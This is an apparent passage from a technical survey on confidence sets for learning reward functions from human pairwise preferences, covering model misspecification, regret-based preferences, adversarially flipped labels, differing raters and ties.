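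When S = 2, δ = 0.05 and all comparisons are at x = 4, the likelihood-ratio set typically excludes the true weight after about 320 answers. After 10,000 answers, the set runs from 0.61 to 0.72.

A weight that is too small can change which policy is best when there are two features, but not when there is only one. Let θ* = (1, 1), and suppose people compare long segments that differ by (4, 0) and short ones that differ by (0, 1). The confidence set then shrinks around (0.66, 0.89). A policy that gains 1 unit of the first feature and loses 0.9 of the second is better by 0.1 under θ* but worse by 0.14 under the estimate, and more data only make the learner more certain of the wrong ranking. The learner can't detect the error from the answers, because (0.66, 0.89) reproduces both observed frequencies exactly.

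A learner that picks its own comparisons also changes how the pairs are weighted. If it switches from short segments to long ones, the best-fitting parameter changes.

Averages of preferences can mislead in a similar way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four answers to a prompt, split into two groups of two. The average log-odds between the groups favour the first group, mostly because people prefer one of its answers to one of the second group's by 98% to 2%. Yet the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives the first group a lower average reward.

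### Why the radius can fail as well

One might hope that the set at least covers the best-fitting parameter with probability 95%. The likelihood-ratio proof doesn't guarantee this. It needs a ratio whose expected growth factor is 1. If p is the true probability of an answer, q₀ the best fit's and q another candidate's, the factor is

p · q/q₀ + (1 − p) · (1 − q)/(1 − q₀)

This equals 1 if p = q₀, but otherwise it can be larger.

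Park, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2023), in *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models*, give an example with two candidates, q = 1/4 and q = 3/4, where the truth is slightly above 1/2. The better fit is 3/4, but the expected factor for the other candidate is 1.67. They prove the failure for a method that splits the data in two, but the radius for a finite class has the same problem. For two candidates and δ = 0.05, the radius is log 2 + log 20 = 3.7, so the set drops 3/4 whenever "no" leads "yes" by four or more answers. This happens 38% of the time with 100 answers, and the rate approaches 50% with many more.

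The guarantee still holds if the probabilities the model allows form a convex set. With a single kind of comparison, they form an interval, so the confidence set in the random-button example covers 0.66. With several kinds of comparison, they usually don't form a convex set.

Park and colleagues replace the likelihood ratio with tests of which of two candidates fits better, designed to remain valid when neither is right. Liu and Harchaoui keep the ellipsoid but correct its size. They replace the dimension d in the squared radius with the trace of H^(−1/2) G H^(−1/2), where H is the Hessian at the best fit and G is the average outer product of one answer's gradient with itself. H and G are equal when the model is right, so the trace is then d. When the model is wrong, they note that the trace can be much smaller than d, but it can also be larger. It is 1.12 instead of 1 for the equal mix of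 long and short segments above. Both methods assume independent data, so neither applies when the learner chooses which pairs to compare.

These methods cover the parameter that fits best, which may still be far from the person's reward. To cover θ* itself, one needs a limit on how wrong the model can be. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) has such a limit, because the only mismatch comes from features that the learner computes from an imperfect guess at hidden states. If ε bounds the error of that guess, T is the length of a trajectory and ζ is the strength of the penalty, the error in the reward parameter is of order

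√(d/n) + Tε/√ζ + √ζ

where I have left out the other constants. More comparisons reduce only the first term. The other two are smallest when ζ is of order Tε, and their sum is then of order √(Tε).

### Judging decisions instead of rewards

Knox and colleagues call a segment's total reward its partial return and argue that people also pay attention to how good the decisions were. Let V*(s) be the highest total reward that an agent can still expect from state s. If actions have predictable effects, the regret of a segment is

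V*(first state) − [sum of rewards + V*(last state)]

This is the amount that the segment's actions cost compared with acting optimally, and it is zero if every action was optimal. (It differs from a learner's regret, which adds up losses over rounds.) The two models are

- partial return: P(first preferred) = σ(sum of first − sum of second)
- regret: P(first preferred) = σ(regret of second − regret of first)

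A van loses 1 point per move and is five moves from its destination. In the first segment it drives two moves towards the destination, and in the second it drives two moves away. The rewards in each segment sum to −2, so the partial-return model predicts that 50% of people prefer each segment. The first segment has regret 0 and the second has regret −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of people prefer the first.

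The models can also rank two segments in opposite orders. In another example from Knox and colleagues, one segment shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash, while the other shows a car scraping the wall and escaping. The first segment has the higher sum of rewards because the scrape is penalised, but the second has the lower regret.

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery task on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. Each subject then judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing subjects who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

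They knew the true rewards, so they could compute each model's predictions directly and had to fit only a scaling factor. The table shows the average negative log-likelihood on held-out answers and the corresponding probability per answer.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model predicts people's preferences better than the partial return model, though neither predicts individual answers well. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, preferences still correlated with how much each segment improved the van's position. When Knox and colleagues learned rewards from small subsets of about 18 to 91 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often. With 181 or more answers, both models always did. The researchers had collected a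 second batch of pairs solely to help the partial return model, which did worse than a random policy without those pairs, so the comparison wasn't biased against it. But their subjects had been taught the rewards on a small map, and regret may describe preferences less well in tasks where people can't recognise good decisions.

The probability of an answer is then no longer σ(⟨x, θ*⟩), so the gradient noise in the confidence set's proofs doesn't average to zero. If people compare segments by regret, they are in effect comparing sums of r + V*(next state) − V*(state), which is the true reward with potential shaping. If the reward is a table with one entry per state and action, some table reproduces the answer probabilities exactly, and the set covers that table instead of the true one. The two tables have the same optimal policies, apart from a constant shift that comparisons of equal-length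 segments cannot determine. With only a few features, the shaped reward is usually not linear in them, and the set shrinks around a parameter that fits the answers only approximately.

To fix this, Knox and colleagues propose putting regret into the likelihood. They approximate V* with policies computed in advance and don't construct a confidence set. The likelihood-ratio argument would still apply with an exact V*, because it works for any class of models that contains the true probabilities. However, V* is a maximum over policies, so the log-likelihood is no longer concave and the extremes of the set are much harder to find.

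### Flipped answers

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) considers an adversary who sees each answer before the learner does and may flip it. The adversary's choice can depend on the answer, so the noise need not average to zero. There is one comparison per episode, and the adversary can flip at most C answers over K episodes. The learner must know C or an upper bound on it.

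A flipped answer does most harm in a direction that few comparisons have tested. Ni and Lai therefore give each comparison a weight, fixed before the answer arrives:

w = min{1, χ/‖x‖_{Σ⁻¹}}, where Σ = λI + (1/κ) Σₜ wₜxₜxₜᵀ

The sum runs over earlier comparisons, and χ is a threshold chosen in advance. The learner then computes the constrained estimate with a penalty, multiplying each answer's log-likelihood by its weight. One flip changes the gradient by wx, whose norm is at most χ, so C flips change it by at most χC. This amount is simply added to the radius:

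β = √λ S + χC + √κ · √(2 log(√(det Σ/λ^d)/δ))

The set contains every allowed θ with ‖θ − θ̂‖_Σ ≤ β, and with probability at least 1 − δ it contains θ* in all K episodes at once. (For binary answers the last term could be halved.) If χ is proportional to 1/C, the added term doesn't grow with C, but the weights become smaller, which slows learning.

Ni and Lai measure performance by the average reward in the worst fraction α of outcomes. For α = 1, which is the ordinary average, their regret bound is of order

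κd√K + κdC

up to logarithms. Flips leave the order of the bound unchanged as long as C is at most about √K, or 77 flips in 6,000 episodes.

The experiments used a two-step task with two reward features, 6,000 episodes, α = 0.2 and ten runs per setting. With 20 flips and known transitions, the weighted method's average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700, depending on the attack, while a method with equal weights and a larger radius averaged about 5,400 to 5,500. Both methods' sets contained θ* throughout every run. A set without correction failed to contain θ* in two of the ten runs with 60 flips and in all ten with 80 flips, or 1.3% of the answers. The learner using the uncorrected set could still have lower regret because the set was smaller.

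This repair works better for rare attacks than for steady carelessness. A person who presses a random button 10% of the time reverses about 5% of their answers, or 300 in 6,000, and the number of reversals grows in proportion to K. The corruption term then grows as fast as the regret of a learner that never improves. If the rate is known, it is better to use 0.05 + 0.9σ(⟨x, θ⟩) as the probability in the likelihood. The likelihood-ratio argument still applies, but the log-likelihood is again no longer concave.

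### Raters who differ

Suppose half of the raters give speed a weight of 3 and the other half a weight of −1. A rater drawn at random prefers the faster segment with probability (σ(3x) + σ(−x))/2, where x is the difference in speed. If x = 0.1, the fitted weight is 0.99, close to the two groups' average of 1. It drops to 0.45 if x = 1 and to 0.03 if x = 3, because each group then answers almost deterministically and their opposing answers nearly cancel. If longer segments increase x, they would make the same raters seem nearly indifferent to speed.

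The proof fails even for the average rater if one person answers several questions in a row. At x = 1, the first answer favours speed 61% of the time. If it does, the rater probably belongs to the first group, and the probability that their next answer also favours speed rises to 80%.

With three or more options, disagreement among raters can also produce cycles, as *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) notes. Suppose three raters rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If each pair appears equally often, the best-fitting rewards are all equal, and the confidence set shrinks around equal rewards. If raters compare A with B twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs, the fit ranks A first and B last. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that for weak preferences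 the fit discards the cyclic part of the log-odds, and gives a three-item example in which the fit ranks a worse item above the best one.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the choice of target as the central question. The target could be an average reward, one reward per subgroup, one per person, or an aggregate that is robust to disagreement. The survey describes several repairs, including personalised models in which the gap is vᵀΘx, where v is a vector of known facts about the rater and Θ is a matrix of unknown weights.

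This gap is linear in the entries of Θ, so the earlier confidence sets apply if v captures the differences between raters. But with ten facts and 50 features, Θ has 500 unknown entries, and the radius grows with that number. Restricting Θ to low rank, as the model in the survey does, reduces the number of unknowns but makes the problem non-convex.

### Raters whose consistency varies

Raters may also have the same preferences and differ only in how reliably they choose according to them. If the probability is σ(s⟨x, θ*⟩) with the same scale s for everyone, s only changes the length of θ*. If s varies but is known, the learner can multiply each difference vector by s and use any of the earlier sets. If s varies and is unknown, the gap is a product of two unknowns, and the step from g to θ in the gradient proofs no longer works.

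Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) estimate both the reward parameter θ and the scale in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. They set the scale to ψ₀ + ⟨γ, ψ⟩, where ψ₀ and ψ are known features of the rater's context and γ is unknown. The term ψ₀ is needed because without it, doubling γ and halving θ would leave every probability unchanged. The scale can be negative for a rater who tends to pick the worse answer.

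The log-likelihood is concave in θ and γ separately, but not jointly, so the algorithm alternates gradient steps between them. The theory requires a starting point close to the truth and a limited interaction between the two estimates. It gives confidence intervals whose coverage is correct as the number of independent comparisons goes to infinity. Unlike a confidence sequence, these intervals have no coverage guarantee for a finite sample or for repeated looks at the data.

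Even when everyone is equally consistent, the noise in their answers may not be logistic. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) simulated comparisons with different kinds of noise. When the noise was standard normal, the usual estimate of one item's score had a bias above 0.16, while an estimator that doesn't assume a noise distribution had almost none. When the noise was logistic, the usual estimate was less biased in most cases.

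### Ties

In the study by Knox and colleagues, subjects could answer "same", which the researchers recorded as half a vote for each segment. Both of their preference models assign zero probability to a tie, so the recorded answers can't have come from either. In the gradient proof, the noise averages to zero only if the probability of a win plus half the probability of a tie equals σ(⟨x, θ*⟩).

Whether counting a tie as half a vote for each segment biases the estimated reward gap depends on how ties arise. Davidson's 1970 extension of the Bradley–Terry model gives a win, a loss and a tie probabilities proportional to e^(z/2), e^(−z/2) and a constant ν, where z is the reward gap. With z = 2 and ν = 1, people prefer the better segment 66.5% of the time, the other 9.0% of the time, and otherwise call it a tie. Half votes then give an estimated gap of 1.3, while discarding the ties gives exactly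 the true gap, 2.

Suppose instead that people answer "same" whenever the difference they perceive, including logistic noise, is smaller than 0.5. Counting each tie as half a vote for each segment gives 1.9, and discarding the ties gives 2.4. It is safer to model all three answers, with ν or the threshold as an additional unknown parameter. If the model of ties is right, the expected growth factor of the likelihood ratio is again 1, so the coverage proof still holds.

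### A parameter bound that is too low

If ‖θ*‖ exceeds S, a confidence set restricted to the ball of radius S can't contain θ*. Removing the restriction afterwards doesn't restore the ellipsoids' coverage guarantee, because their proofs drop the gradient term at the constrained estimate, which is justified only when θ* is in the ball. The constant κ is also too small because it doesn't account for slopes that occur at θ*.

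If the bound S on the parameter's size is too small, the confidence set can shrink around the wrong value, and its size does not reveal the error. Suppose there is one feature, with θ* = 3, comparisons at x = 1, and S = 2. The constrained estimate settles at 2, and the likelihood-ratio set shrinks around it. An estimate that stays on the boundary suggests that S may be too small, though separated data have the same effect.

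The first half of the likelihood-ratio proof suggests a repair, because its average over a ball is a fair bet against θ* even if θ* lies outside that ball. So one can average over many balls at once. Let A_S be the average of exp(−ℓ(θ)) over the ball of radius S, and keep every θ, of any norm, with

ℓ(θ) < log(1/δ) − log(½A₂ + ¼A₄ + ⅛A₈ + …)

This set has time-uniform coverage without any assumed bound on θ*. Compared with choosing S = 8 from the start, it raises the limit on ℓ by at most log 8, about 2.1. In the example, after about 200 comparisons at the expected frequencies, the whole set lies above 2, which shows that S = 2 was wrong. The averages are as hard to compute as the single integral.
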